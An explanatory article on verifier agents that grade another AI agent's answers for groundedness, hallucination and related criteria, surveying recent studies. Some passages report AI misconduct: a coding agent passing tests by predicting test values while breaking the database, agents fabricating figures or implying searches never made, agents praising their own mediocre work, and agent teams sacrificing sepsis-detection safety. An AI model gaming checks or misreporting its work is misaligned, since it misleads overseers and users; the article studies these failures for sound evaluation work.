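# Verifier agents that score another agent's answer for groundedness, hallucination, specificity, coverage and usefulness

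## The worker, the verifier and the five criteria

A verifier agent is an AI system that rates another AI system's answer to a task on several criteria, usually with reasons. The software that runs the two systems can then accept the answer, send it back for another attempt or discard it. Developers build verifiers because human reviewers are slow and expensive, and because an answer can look finished while parts of it are wrong. Nowicki and Bhat (2026), in *Outcomes*, describe how a tidy, footnoted research brief from an agent tends to go wrong. It may cover one topic thinly, misquote a source or cite a press release instead of the original filing.

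The worker is the agent that does the task. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (June 2025) describes agents as large language models that use tools autonomously in a loop. A large language model by itself takes in text and produces text. An agent can also call a tool, such as a web search or a program that runs code, and use the result to choose its next step, repeating this until it has an answer.

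Besides its answer, the worker leaves a transcript and an outcome. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (January 2026) defines the transcript as the complete record of an attempt, including every tool call and intermediate result, and the outcome as the state of things at the end. A flight-booking agent may end by saying "Your flight has been booked", but the outcome is whether the booking database holds a reservation. The verifier in *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) receives both kinds of material: the task, the record of the run, the final answer, the files as the worker left them and, where one exists, a copy of the files from before the run.

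An invented case makes this concrete. A city has opened a bus lane, and someone asks an agent whether the lane worked and what it cost. The worker finds three sources:

- Source A: morning journeys on route 12 fell from 40 to 34 minutes.
- Source B: the scheme cost $2.0 million against a budget of $1.6 million.
- Source C: 30 of 50 shops say they lost customers.

The worker's answer makes four claims, a claim being one statement that a reader can check by itself:

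1. Morning journey times on route 12 fell by 15%.
2. Buses across the city got much faster.
3. The scheme cost $2.0 million.
4. Passenger numbers rose by 8%.

### What the verifier reads and returns

A verifier for the bus-lane answer would read the question, the four claims, the evidence and a rubric. Evidence means the sources, tool results and files that the verifier checks claims against, in this case sources A, B and C. The rubric is the written list of criteria it applies.

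A verifier that can't see the evidence can judge little beyond how plausible an answer sounds. In an example from *GroundEval* (2026), an agent running on DeepSeek-V4-Pro had to determine whether someone called Jamie had created a page in Confluence, a shared document system, on a certain date. The agent replied that Jamie had not, and that Sam had created the relevant page instead. The models Kimi-K2.6 and ChatGPT-5.5 saw only the question and this reply, and scored it 0.90 and 0.85. A rule-based check of the agent's actions gave it 0 because the agent had never searched the documents it was making a statement about. This is a single worked example, so it doesn't show how often the failure happens.

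A second reason to supply the evidence is that a language model may mark a claim as true because it fits what the model learned in training. *VeriGraph* (2026), a project on agents that analyse data, therefore gives the verifier for open-ended questions a short summary of what the worker found during its run, so that the score depends on those findings and not on the verifier's training.

The wording of the rubric also matters. Anthropic's *Define outcomes*, the documentation for a grading feature, recommends criteria such as "The CSV contains a price column with numeric values" over "The data looks good", because vague criteria produce noisy verdicts. Two people could settle the first by opening the file, but they might disagree about the second, and a model that applies it twice to the same data may well reach different verdicts.

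A verifier usually returns scores, reasons for them, and a verdict on the whole answer. The format varies considerably between systems. A verifier prompt in *Harness Engineering in LLM Tool Use via Agent-Native Reusable Tool Primitives* (2026) requires a pass or fail on each of four criteria, including whether the result meets the objective and whether the tool ran without errors. The step passes only if it meets all four; otherwise the verifier writes feedback for the agent that made the plan. This verifier judges one tool call at a time. *VeriGraph*'s verifier for questions with a known answer returns a whole number from 0 to 3. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) separates a score for how the agent carried out the task from a label for whether the task succeeded.

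Besides pass or fail, Sun and colleagues' verifier can return "not verified", meaning that it could not establish the point either way. A check that crashes or runs out of time never counts in the answer's favour. The separate verdict is useful to readers because a claim that could not be checked calls for a different response from one that was refuted.

Other writers call the verifier a judge, a grader, an evaluator or a critic, and some use "verifier" for something narrower. *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (2026) uses the word for a single pass-or-fail check attached to a task, such as whether a figure falls within a set tolerance.

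### Five criteria in place of one score

Each of the five criteria puts a different question to the answer:

- Groundedness: does the evidence support what the answer claims?
- Hallucination: does the answer contain anything that the evidence contradicts or that the worker made up?
- Specificity: how precisely does the answer commit itself to facts, figures, names and conditions?
- Coverage: how many of the points that the answer needed to make does it make?
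- Usefulness: how far does the answer help its reader do what they asked for help with?

There is no standard list of criteria, and working systems use different ones. Anthropic's research system used factual accuracy, citation accuracy, completeness, source quality and tool efficiency. *VeriGraph* uses accuracy, completeness and hallucination for questions with a known answer. Both lists include completeness and, under different names, support from evidence, but neither has specificity or usefulness as a separate criterion.

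Instead of scoring five criteria, the verifier could give the answer one overall score. In *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, a survey of rubrics, Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) borrow three terms from educational assessment to describe the options. A holistic rubric yields one overall judgment, an analytic rubric scores several dimensions separately, and an atomic rubric breaks everything down into yes-or-no statements. They object that a single judgment gives little insight into why a model succeeded or failed. For example, a score of 6 out of 10 doesn't show whether an answer is accurate but incomplete and needs more research, or complete but partly invented and needs deletions.

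Separate criteria also let a model grade matters of taste with some consistency. In a March 2026 account of agents that build web pages, Anthropic replaced the question "Is this design beautiful?" with four criteria: whether the design forms a coherent whole, shows original decisions, is technically sound, and is usable. Because these were scored separately, the developer could give more weight to coherence and originality, where the worker's pages were bland, than to execution and usability, where the worker already did well.

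Separate scores also help product teams see what a reviewer improves. *Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher* (gauravanand, 2026), a post on Microsoft's Copilot blog, reports that when a second model began to review drafts from the company's research agent, scores on a benchmark of 100 research tasks rose by 3.33 points for breadth and depth of analysis, 3.04 for presentation and 2.58 for factual accuracy. The differences between those gains are small, but they suggest that the reviewer helped at least as much by filling gaps as by catching errors, which an overall score would not have shown.

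A single verifier can score several criteria. Anthropic tried separate judges for the components of its research rubric and found that a single call to one model, returning scores from 0.0 to 1.0 and a pass-or-fail grade, was the most consistent and the closest to human judgment. With five scores, someone has to decide how to combine them, and a model can easily base all five on one overall impression of the answer.

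### From model judges to rubric grading

The practice of having one language model grade another's output got its usual name, LLM-as-a-judge, in 2023. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) argued that no fixed program could mark the open-ended answers chatbots now gave, and that human graders were too slow and expensive. Their judge compared two answers, graded one answer alone, or graded an answer against a reference solution. The verdicts of GPT-4, a leading model of the time, matched human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another. Zheng and colleagues also reported that judges favoured whichever answer came first, favoured longer answers, and perhaps favoured their own. GPT-4 sometimes accepted wrong solutions to maths problems that it could solve when asked separately. Much of this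 early judging gave an overall verdict without scoring separate criteria. Over the next three years, as Chen and colleagues recount, researchers moved towards explicit criteria and began to use them in training as well as in testing. In 2026 rubric grading was added to agent products. Microsoft introduced a reviewing step called Critique in March, and in May Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) announced Outcomes, in which a separate grader checks an agent's work against a rubric that the developer writes.

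### How a verifier differs from its neighbours

A unit test is a short piece of code that runs a program and checks for a fixed result. Anthropic's guide to evaluating agents says such checks are fast, cheap, objective and easy to reproduce, but can reject valid answers that do not match the expected pattern. For example, the model Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking problem as written because it found a loophole in the airline's policy that gave the customer a better result. Tests can also pass faulty work. *One question I'd ask every team building agents* (Lorica, 2026) retells a case from the computer scientist Ion Stoica, in which a coding agent made a simple database about six times faster and passed every test, but the database no longer stored data. The test values followed a predictable pattern, so the agent's code could calculate each value the test was about to request. A verifier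 that reads the code against the original request has some chance of noticing this, but only if it checks whether the database stores anything. A verifier can also run tests and use the results as evidence.

Developers train a reward model to score answers, then use the scores to train another model. Sun and colleagues object that these scores come with no evidence that anyone could inspect afterwards, and they make the same objection to verifiers that return only a score. They examined one such verifier on 180 runs, five for each of 36 computer tasks. It scored 139 of the runs between 0.45 and 0.55, and the median gap between the best and second-best run on a task was 0.049, so the scores gave little basis for choosing between runs. Their own verifier, which records a check and its result for each requirement, ranked a successful run first on 30 of the 36 tasks. The score-only verifier did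 so on 24 with the same underlying model, and on about 28 in its strongest published setup, which uses a different model. Some of the advantage may come from the way they counted successes. A task counted as a success if any run tied for first had passed, and sorting runs into five verdicts, as their verifier does, will produce more ties for first than assigning decimal scores.

Verifiers differ from reward models more in how they are used than in how they are built. *VeriGraph* uses its verifier's score to train the worker, so its verifier also serves as a reward model. A verifier in a finished product typically leaves the worker's model unchanged and decides only what happens to the answer.

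Developers still calibrate verifiers against human reviewers, who notice things that no criterion mentions. People testing Anthropic's research system saw that early versions kept choosing web pages optimized for search engines over lower-ranked academic papers and personal blogs. The developers then added guidance on source quality to the agents' instructions. A verifier can score far more answers than people could read, but it applies only the rubric it has, so a gap in the rubric remains until somebody notices it. In some products, the reviewer also edits the answer. Microsoft says that in Critique, GPT writes the report and Claude then reviews and improves it.

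Having the worker check itself takes the fewest resources. Nowicki and Bhat agree that putting the same rubric in the worker's instructions helps it aim for the criteria. But the worker will report a pass whenever it judges that it has passed, and it will not reopen a page it has already cited to see whether the quotation is exact. In its account of the web-page agents, Anthropic reports that agents tend to praise their own work confidently even when a human observer would find it plainly mediocre. A separate verifier is also lenient at first, but the developer found it far easier to make that verifier sceptical than to make a worker critical of its own output.

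## What makes a verifier separate from the worker

A verifier can be separate from the worker in three respects, and a system may have any one of them without the others:

- Context: the verifier starts a new session and does not see the worker's reasoning.
- Model: the verifier runs on a different language model.
- Evidence: the verifier can consult sources and tools itself, so it doesn't depend on what the worker passes on.

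Claim 4 of the bus-lane answer is that passenger numbers rose by 8%, but none of the three sources mentions passenger numbers. The worker might have noted during its run that new bus lanes usually attract passengers, then put a figure on that expectation. A reviewer in the same session would read the note and might take it as support. A reviewer in a new session wouldn't see the note, but if it were the same model, it may well share the expectation and find 8% plausible. A different model might or might not be more sceptical. Only a verifier that reads sources A, B and C can establish that none of them supports the figure.

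### A fresh context

A language model's output is influenced by everything already in its session. By the end of a task, the session contains the worker's plans, its reasons for trusting one source over another, and its earlier drafts, most of which favour the answer it settled on. A model that reviews the answer in the same session reads all of this too. Starting a new session removes this material and shortens the text, so the reviewer is less likely to miss details. Song (2026) makes a similar argument in *Cross-Context Review* and cites Tsui's finding that 14 open models without reasoning training left uncorrected, on average, 64.5% of the errors in their own output that they did correct when the same errors came from outside.

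This argument relies on a weak assumption, that the session caused the mistake. If the worker went wrong because of something it learned in training, a second copy of the model in a new session has the same training.

Song's own experiment only modestly supports reviewing in a fresh context. Song planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, documentation and presentation script, then had Claude Opus 4.6, which had written the pieces, review them. Reviews in a fresh session scored 28.6% on F1, which combines the share of planted errors found with the share of complaints that were right. A single review in the original session scored 27.1%, and the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.26). A second review in the original session scored 21.7%, significantly worse than a fresh review. The paper's first version also claimed that a fresh review beat a single review in the original session,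 but Song withdrew that claim after excluding results that might not have been unedited model output. In every condition, the reviewers found fewer than 30% of the planted errors.

Song's fresh-context reviewers saw only the finished text. A verifier that scores all five criteria also needs the question and the evidence, so a developer should withhold only the worker's reasoning. This requires little more than an extra session. The grader in Anthropic's Outcomes also has a fresh context.

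### A different model

Every model has blind spots that come from its training. A verifier that shares a blind spot with the worker will miss the resulting errors, even in a fresh session. Choosing a verifier from another developer may help, but it doesn't guarantee different blind spots. Developers train on much of the same public text, and some train their models on the output of other developers' models, so models from different developers can still make the same errors.

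Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested this with 37 open models and nine sets of problems, from Sudoku and mathematics to general knowledge. Models judged their own solutions, those of other models in their family (such as Llama 3 models of different sizes), and those of other families. To compare the pairings, Lu and colleagues defined verifier gain:

verifier gain = share of accepted answers that are right − share of all the worker's answers that are right

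Suppose a worker gets 60 of 100 answers right, and a verifier accepts 54 of the right answers and 12 of the 40 wrong ones. Then 82% of the accepted answers (54 of 66) are right, a gain of 22 points over the worker's 60%. If the verifier misses the same kinds of errors the worker makes and accepts 24 wrong answers instead of 12, the share falls to 69% and the gain to 9 points. The gain estimates how much accuracy would improve if the worker kept trying until the verifier accepted an answer.

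Gains from verification were largest when the verifier and the solver came from different model families, smaller within a family and smallest when a model checked itself. The prompt presented every answer as a student's work, in a separate session from the one that produced it, yet self-checks still achieved little. Models that were better at solving the problems were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves and from models in the same family. Across 132 pairings of different models, verifiers accepted more wrong answers when the two models' solutions were more similar.

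Shared blind spots may be only part of the explanation. Lu and colleagues suggest that a second check finds little when a model already checks itself while solving. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, compared with 1–2% for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

The experiment also counts pairings between DeepSeek and Qwen as cross-family, although its DeepSeek models are versions of Qwen that DeepSeek retrained on the output of its own larger model. A verifier unrelated to the worker might do better than the cross-family average. The verifiers had no sources to consult. Gains were larger in logic and mathematics, where checking is often easier than solving, than in factual recall, where a verifier needs much the same knowledge as the worker.

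Judges may also favour their own output, which is called self-preference. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested for this in 12 judges that marked yes-or-no criteria. They measured how often a judge wrongly passed a criterion that its own output had failed, and divided this by the rate for unrelated models. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. On a coding benchmark where unit tests settled every criterion, eight of the 12 judges had ratios clearly above 1. Claude Sonnet 4.5's was 1.8, and GPT-5's was 20. GPT-5 gave the right verdict 97% of the time, so its ratio compares two small error rates. On a test of simple instructions, such as avoiding commas, only two judges showed a statistically significant preference, and on medical conversations some judges were harsher on their own output than on that of others.

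Precise criteria therefore don't remove self-preference, and Pombal and colleagues found that judges also favour models from their own family. A majority vote among judges from five families reduced this bias but didn't eliminate it. A ratio above 1 doesn't prove favouritism, since a model that overlooked a bug while writing code may overlook it again while judging, but wrong answers get through in either case.

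A model that checks itself can also be too strict. *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026) found that self-review caught more errors than any other arrangement but produced no significant gain in accuracy, partly because it also rejected 35% of the answers that were already right. A reviewer from another model family caught fewer errors but produced the only significant gain. It made 2.3 rejections per useful repair, compared with 6.6 for self-review. The study attributes the better-targeted rejections to the reviewer's capability, so the result is weaker evidence for using a different model family than it first appears.

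Microsoft's Critique pairs models from different developers. Claude reviews GPT's draft for sources, completeness and grounding, then rewrites it. On DRACO, a benchmark that scores research reports against rubrics, gauravanand reports that Microsoft's agent with Critique beat Perplexity Deep Research by 7.0 points, or 13.88%. This comparison doesn't isolate the reviewer's effect, because Perplexity's system is a separate product that ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and may also search and draft differently. The judge, GPT-5.2, was from the same family as the model that wrote Microsoft's drafts, so it may have favored Microsoft's reports.

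Critique's gains of about three points on several dimensions over Microsoft's own single-model agent come closer to isolating the effect of a second model. But Critique also adds a second pass. To separate the two effects, Microsoft would need to have GPT review and rewrite its own draft in a fresh session, and gauravanand reports no such test. Claude also becomes a second author when it rewrites the draft, and the published description includes no later check on what Claude adds.

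### Access to the evidence

The same answer can be grounded in one set of sources but not in another. A verifier that receives only the answer has to give the same verdict in both cases, so it will be wrong in one of them. A more capable model has the same problem, except where it learned the relevant facts in training.

Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) make this argument in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* and test it by giving the same judges the same material with and without the source. In one case, a user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house, and the assistant replied that the passages it had found did not allow an estimate. A judge that saw only this reply found nothing wrong with it in three attempts. When the judge also saw the passages, it pointed out that one of them gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot.

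On 1,100 claims, three judges had a balanced accuracy of 0.565 to 0.587 without the source and 0.775 to 0.795 with it, where 0.5 is chance. The most expensive judge cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest, but without the source the three scored within 0.022 of each other. This favours giving a judge better evidence over choosing a better judge. However, the advantage of having the source shrank to almost nothing on summaries of long documents.

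A verifier needs the right evidence, and adding more can make it less accurate. When Kumar and colleagues gave the judge a correct reference summary along with a news article, its balanced accuracy fell from 0.769 to 0.618. The judge began to flag accurate sentences, probably because the reference left them out. A reference did help on questions with a single right answer.

Evidence also includes the record of what the worker did. In the Confluence example from *GroundEval*, Kimi-K2.6 praised the agent for checking "all Confluence activity on that date". The agent had never opened the page that would have proved it wrong, which a list of its tool calls would have shown.

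A verifier that sees the tool output can still be wrong if the output is misleading. Jeffries (2026), in *Who Verifies the Tools?*, studied a research assistant for a historical archive. When asked for documents from 1920, one of its tools printed "Found 20 document(s)". The archive held 4,772, but the tool never returned more than 20. A worker that reports 20 documents has read the output correctly, and a verifier that compares the answer with the output will accept the wrong count.

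Jeffries wrote false answers based on four types of defect in the tools' wording. Three verifiers judged each answer twice, once with the misleading wording and once with a clear description of the same result. For hidden search limits, shortened lists and estimates presented as exact, they accepted the false answers 90 times out of 90 with the misleading wording and never with the clear wording. For the fourth type, document numbers that are easily mistaken for page-scan numbers, clear wording reduced acceptance only from 18 of 30 to 14 of 30. Jeffries recommends having software validate these numbers.

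Jeffries also varied the question and the evidence for 46 false answers that agents had actually written. The table gives the share of verdicts that accepted those false answers.

| Question to the verifier | Tool output only | Tool output plus the missing facts |
|---|---|---|
| Is the answer supported? | 96% | 61% |
| Is the answer correct? | 98% | 0% |

The verifiers could recognize these errors only when they had the missing facts and a question that prompted them to use them. Jeffries chose the cases from known defects in one system, so the figures don't show how common such failures are.

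A verifier with independent access to the data can avoid this problem. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) defines a judge that reaches its verdict by running its own checks, such as retrieving a document or inspecting files. In the archive, such a verifier could count the documents directly in the database, whereas running the same search tool again would only return the same 20.

Evidence can also go missing before it reaches the verifier. *Does the Judge See What the Evaluation Requires?* (Xia, Lu and colleagues, 2026) examines software that converts records of agent runs into text for a judge. The software left out every structured tool call, so 53 of the 60 steps under judgment appeared blank. The automatic checks still passed. Matching file fingerprints, for example, showed only that the text had not changed since the software produced it.

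The judges could answer "cannot decide". When the text ended at the blank step, Claude Opus 5 gave that answer in at least one of two attempts for every such step. Four other judges often reported errors in actions they could not see, and one of them flagged 22 of 27 blank steps that were correct. After Xia and colleagues restored the tool calls, Claude Opus 5 flagged 20 out of 30 faulty steps in these shortened records, up from 2. Developers therefore can't tell from a verdict alone whether the verifier saw the evidence, and have to compare its input with the original record.

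### Responsibility for the whole answer

An agent may have its own context and full access to the evidence and still not check anything. In *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews et al., 2026), each team had a manager and eight coders, all running the same Claude model in separate contexts. The teams built programs to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis. Each program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep costs low, which was impossible with the data provided. Teams tended to sacrifice safety. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of cases their programs caught was 59 percentage points lower than with a single agent. The gap was about 35 points with two other models and small with the remaining two.

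Having the agents review one another's work did not reliably close the gap. Neither did giving each coder a dedicated reviewer or telling reviewers to consider the safety of the whole system. Agents in teams were less likely to run the finished program on real data, so they found fewer dangerous results, and they were less likely to fix the ones they found.

Naming one coder as safety lead, with responsibility for the whole program and authority to change any file, worked better. Averaged over the five models, this raised the share of cases caught by 26 points, about as much as replacing the team with a single agent. Testing, discovering and fixing problems statistically accounted for 76% of that gain, although Srinivasan and colleagues observed these behaviours rather than assigning them at random. Adding a written safety specification raised the gain to 32 points. On a second task, a news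 recommender, the safety lead alone made almost no difference on average, while the lead and the specification together gained 8.5 points.

Verifiers that each check one part of an answer could leave the same gap. In the bus-lane case, one could approve the journey times and another the cost, and neither would detect that the answer leaves out the shops that lost customers.

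## Groundedness and hallucination

A claim is grounded if the available evidence supports it, so a verifier needs a test for what counts as support. *VeriTrail* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) uses a strict test in which the source must imply the whole claim strongly enough that a careful reader would infer it without assumptions or outside knowledge.

Claim 1 of the bus-lane answer passes this test, even though "15%" appears nowhere in source A. The source gives a fall from 40 to 34 minutes, and 6 minutes is 15% of 40. A verifier that only searched the source for matching text would wrongly reject the claim.

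### Groundedness and truth

Whether a claim is true depends on the world, and the evidence may be wrong or incomplete. The bus-lane claims about cost and passengers could fall into any of four cases, depending on facts outside the three sources:

| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| Grounded | Source B gives the cost as $2.0 million, and the city did pay that much. | Source B gives $2.0 million, but its author overlooked a later bill. |
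| Ungrounded | The worker guessed that passenger numbers rose by 8%, and they did. | The worker guessed 8%, but passenger numbers fell. |

A groundedness check can't separate the two columns. The count of 20 documents in Jeffries's archive study, for instance, was grounded and false.

It is less clear how a verifier should treat an ungrounded claim that is true. Readers can't tell a lucky guess from an unlucky one, which is a good reason to reject both. But answers also rely on ordinary knowledge that no source spells out, such as the fact that a bus lane keeps most cars out, and a verifier that rejected every such statement would be useless. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025), a set of factuality tests from Google, lets a judge pass claims that don't require grounding, though the judge then has to decide which claims those are.

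Results from *VeriGraph* show that groundedness and accuracy can be only loosely linked. Its data-analysis agent records every value it computes and can attach factual claims only to recorded values. When it draws further conclusions, it must cite the earlier claims they rest on. On four benchmarks, 87.6% of the claims in its answers had recoverable support, compared with 73.6% for an agent running on Claude 4.5 Opus, but their overall performance scores were almost identical, at 73.7 and 73.2. The record guarantees that a claim has some origin in the data, but the agent can still describe a value misleadingly, and someone has to read the description to notice.

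### Contradiction, fabrication and overreach

Hallucination covers two failures. In a contradiction, the evidence shows that the claim is wrong. For example, if the answer had put the cost at $1.6 million, source B would contradict it. In a fabrication, the worker states something for which it has no source, such as the 8% rise in passenger numbers. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* lists both as errors.

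A verifier can prove a contradiction with one passage, but to establish a fabrication it has to search all the evidence and find no support, so an incomplete search can make a sound claim look invented. The verifier also can't tell where a claim came from. The 8% might be a real figure from the worker model's training data, but in practice a verifier has to treat a specific detail without a source as made up.

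Contradictions can be hard to spot too, especially in minor details. In one test that Cheng and colleagues describe, models answer questions about images, and a judge checks the replies against a list of facts written by people. One model's description of a mural covered all four essential facts but said the artist's signature was white when it was black. The judge caught this error. Measured against human annotations, it found 78% of contradictions, and 63% of the contradictions it reported were real.

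Agents also make claims about their own actions, such as "I checked all three sources" or "I ran the tests". A verifier can check these claims only against the transcript or the outcome. They are often easier to check than other claims, because software can search a log for the tool call. But a factual claim may also imply an action. In the Confluence example, the agent's reply about Jamie implied a search that it had never made.

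Tool outputs can also serve as evidence for ordinary factual claims. Somerstep, Guha and colleagues (2026), in *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability*, had a judge rate from 1 to 5 how well the tool outputs supported an agent's claims. The agent ran on Kimi-k2.5 and attempted almost 5,000 simulated workplace tasks. It averaged 3.7 for grounding and 4.08 for following the intended steps. When a simulated user helped, the agent completed more of the steps, but its grounding score fell. Kimi-k2.5 also wrote the tasks and simulated the tools and the user, so the scores may not apply to real workplaces.

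A verifier gains from scoring both groundedness and hallucination only if the two aren't simply opposites, which depends on how hallucination is defined. Metropolitansky and Larson use "closed-domain hallucination" for any unsupported content in an answer that was meant to stick to its sources, so an answer with half its claims grounded has the other half hallucinated. *DiVA* (Huang, Yang and Arase, 2026) instead uses "hallucination" for plausible content that is factually incorrect. By that definition, a claim copied faithfully from a mistaken source would be a hallucination, but a correct guess that the sources don't support would not.

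Under the narrower definition of hallucination, which covers only contradictions and fabrications, a claim can be neither grounded nor hallucinated. Claim 2 of the bus-lane answer is an example. Source A covers one route in the morning, and the worker turned this into "buses across the city" and added "much". The claim has a source and no evidence contradicts it, but it says more than the source does. This is always a failure of groundedness. Whether it is also a hallucination depends on the definition, so developers should specify one in the rubric. Judges are likely to miss such errors, since they respond only weakly when an answer's wording is stronger than its source.

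A claim can be both supported and contradicted if one source backs it and another disputes it. Metropolitansky and Larson reserve the verdict "inconclusive" for ambiguous or conflicting evidence. Except when sources conflict, every hallucination in the narrow sense is also an ungrounded claim, so separate 0-to-1 scores for groundedness and hallucination will overlap heavily. A developer would learn more from the share of grounded claims and a list of the contradictions and fabrications.

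### Checking an answer claim by claim

A model that judges a whole answer in one go can easily miss a single bad sentence. The common alternative goes back to FActScore, a method from 2023 that, as Huang and colleagues recount, breaks a text into atomic facts and verifies each against reference material. Two methods from 2024 changed parts of this. SAFE used a search engine to look for evidence, and VeriScore extracted only claims that can be verified. Most later versions follow roughly the same steps:

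1. Split the answer into claims that make sense by themselves.
2. Drop what cannot be checked, such as opinions, advice and greetings. "The lane is a credit to the city" would go.
3. Find the passages, tool results or files that bear on each claim.
4. Judge whether they support it.
5. Divide the number of supported claims by the number of claims checked.

groundedness = supported claims ÷ checkable claims

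For step 4, one judge prompt suggests a simple test: put "according to the citation" in front of the statement and see whether the sentence is still accurate. "According to source A, buses across the city got much faster" clearly isn't. The bus-lane answer comes out as follows:

| Claim | Evidence | Grounded? | Hallucination? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Route 12 journeys fell by 15% | Source A: 40 to 34 minutes | Yes | No |
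| 2. Buses across the city got much faster | Source A: one route, mornings only | No | Only by the broad definition |
| 3. The scheme cost $2.0 million | Source B | Yes | No |
| 4. Passenger numbers rose by 8% | None | No | Yes, a fabrication |

Groundedness is 2/4, or 50%. Hallucination affects two of the four claims by the broad definition and one by the narrow definition.

Other scoring rules give different results for the same verdicts. Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025) give half a point for partial support in *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, which is also the source of the prompt with the "according to" test. With half a point for claim 2, the answer scores 2.5/4, or 62.5%. They also calculate a second figure that counts only sentences with a citation. If the worker had cited a source for every claim except the fabricated one, that figure would be 2.5/3, or 83%,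 because it would leave out the fabrication. In Google's tests, one ungrounded claim fails the whole response. Anyone comparing groundedness figures from different systems needs to know which rule produced each one.

How the verifier divides an answer into claims also affects the score. It might split claim 1 into "morning journey times on route 12 fell" and "the fall was 15%". The answer would then have three supported claims out of five, or 60%, although its text is the same. If the verifier splits too little, a sentence that combines an observation with a guess gets a single verdict for both.

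Both the claim and the evidence can lack necessary context. If the worker had written "They fell by 15%", the verifier would have to work out what "they" referred to before checking the claim. Metropolitansky and Larson give the example of a source sentence, "He served as its CEO from 2006-2010", which can't confirm anything about John Smith or Company X by itself. Their verifier first selects relevant sentences, but when it reaches the original documents, it gives the judge the full passages around those sentences.

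Some claims are supported only by several sources together. A reader can work out from sources A and B that the scheme cost about $333,000 for each minute it took off the morning journey on route 12. Neither source supports this alone, so a verifier that compares the claim with one document at a time will reject it. Thakur and colleagues compared each sentence with only the first passage it cited, to limit the cost of human labelling. They had also tried showing the judging model several passages together, but it seemed to judge less well.

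Averaging yes-or-no verdicts on claims treats every claim as equally important and every error as equally bad. If the source gives $2.0 million, a claim of $2.1 million and a claim of $20 million each count as one unsupported claim. Huang and colleagues object to yes-or-no verdicts for this reason and built DiVA, a verifier that scores answers on a continuous scale. DiVA searches for evidence, condenses it and passes the result to a scoring component trained on pairs of better and worse answers.

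DiVA was tested on 940 general-knowledge questions, each with three answers of differing accuracy. With a small open model, it picked the most accurate answer 88% of the time. The same model reached 80% when it searched but gave ordinary verdicts, and a trained scorer without search reached 72%. On this test, access to evidence made more difference than the finer scale. People also find it hard to grade errors by size, and the three annotators who checked the rankings agreed with one another only 65% of the time.

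### Verifiers that gather their own evidence

*Nomad* (Jia, Kamboj and colleagues, 2026) also has a verifier that searches, designed to depend on the worker as little as possible. Nomad explores collections of documents for findings that nobody has asked about. Its worker, the explorer, searches documents, databases and the web until it has a finding to submit. The verifier receives only the text of that finding, without its citations or the explorer's reasoning and tool calls.

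The verifier breaks the finding into sub-claims and checks each with its own tool calls until it can mark it true or false. The score is the average of these marks, and the explorer gets the reasons for each one. In a published run, the explorer argued that hiring more health and care workers would soften the effects of automation on the job market. The verifier searched again for the figures behind this, including a shortage of 11 million health workers by 2030. It found the evidence strong but noted that the effect on workers' share of national income was still an inference, and gave 8 out of 10.

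Removing the citations stops the verifier from accepting a claim because it looks well referenced. But the verifier might then confirm a claim from one document when the explorer had cited another that doesn't support it. Nomad deals with this later by separately checking the citations in the finished report.

Jia and colleagues reason that an invented claim is unlikely to survive an independent search. This is plausible for facts the explorer made up, but the search doesn't help where a source is wrong, because both agents use the same sources and tools. If a verifier with web access finds support on a page the explorer never opened, it will also pass a claim that the explorer guessed. The score then measures something between groundedness and truth. Many users would prefer that, but the score no longer shows whether the explorer relied on its evidence.

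If Nomad's verifier reaches its turn limit before settling a sub-claim, the sub-claim scores 0. False sub-claims also score 0, so the score doesn't distinguish them from unsettled ones, whereas Sun and colleagues use a separate "not verified" verdict. Jia and colleagues also recommend a verifier model that rarely hallucinates, even if it reasons less well, because its job is to check claims, not produce new ones.

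### Four types of claim

Kamelhar (2026), in *GSAR*, sorts claims into more than two groups. The system is for teams of agents that investigate faults in computer systems and write a joint report. Its judge assigns each claim to one of four types:

- Grounded: the evidence supports the claim.
- Ungrounded: the evidence doesn't support it.
- Contradicted: the evidence conflicts with it.
- Complementary: the claim offers a different view that neither repeats nor conflicts with the grounded claims.

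Suppose one agent links a slow service to an overloaded processor and another links it to a network fault in the same region. Both could be right, and an engineer would want to know about both. A system with only the first three types would probably label the second explanation ungrounded.

Each claim also has a weight for the kind of evidence involved, such as 1.0 for a direct match with a tool's output, 0.95 for specific data and 0.60 for an inference. The score is

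S = (G + K) ÷ (G + K + U + ρX)

where G, K, U and X are the total weights of the grounded, complementary, ungrounded and contradicted claims. The penalty ρ can be anything from 0 to 1, and the default is 0.5. A report with a score of 0.80 or more goes out. Between 0.65 and 0.80 the system rewrites the summary from the existing evidence, and below 0.65 it investigates again.

For the bus-lane answer, claims 1 and 3 are specific data with a weight of 0.95 each. If claims 2 and 4 count as inferences, the score is 1.9 ÷ (1.9 + 1.2), or 0.61. This is higher than the unweighted share of 0.50 because unsupported inferences have a low weight. If the worker then finds a fourth source showing that passenger numbers fell, claim 4 moves from ungrounded to contradicted, its weight in the formula halves, and the score rises to 1.9 ÷ (1.9 + 0.6 + 0.3), or 0.68. The answer moves from "investigate again"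 to "rewrite" even though it has got worse.

Kamelhar introduced the penalty to keep contradictions from dropping out of the score, and it does. But even when the penalty is at its maximum of 1, a contradicted claim lowers the score only as much as an unsupported claim of the same weight. A developer who considers contradictions worse would have to change the formula or handle them separately.

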